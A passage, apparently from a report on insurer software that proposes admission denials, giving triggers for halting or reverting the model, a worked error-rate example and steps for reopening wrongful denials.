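| One wrong denial that probably contributed to a death or lasting injury | Stop proposed denials for that service the same day, and read all similar cases |
| A group's denial rate is more than twice everyone else's, and charts don't justify the difference | Have clinicians decide that group's requests without the model's output |
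| Readmissions or deaths exceed the expected rate by more than chance would explain | Return to the previous process while clinicians investigate |
| An untested version or threshold is in use | Restore the last tested one |

In the worked example, clinicians found that 18 of the 181 unappealed denials were wrong, so the software would have to stop proposing denials. A system with a 1 percent error rate would reach the limit by chance only about once every six or seven years.

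The table omits the overturn rate because a limit on reversals would give the insurer, which decides the first appeal of a refused admission, a reason to uphold wrong denials. If the rate changes suddenly, clinicians should read more charts.

After withdrawing a model, the insurer should reopen the denials it issued while using it and contact the patients it wrongly refused. It should also keep sampling new denials. If the error rate stays just as high without the model, the cause is more likely to be the reviewers' criteria, their workload or how the insurer pays its contractor.
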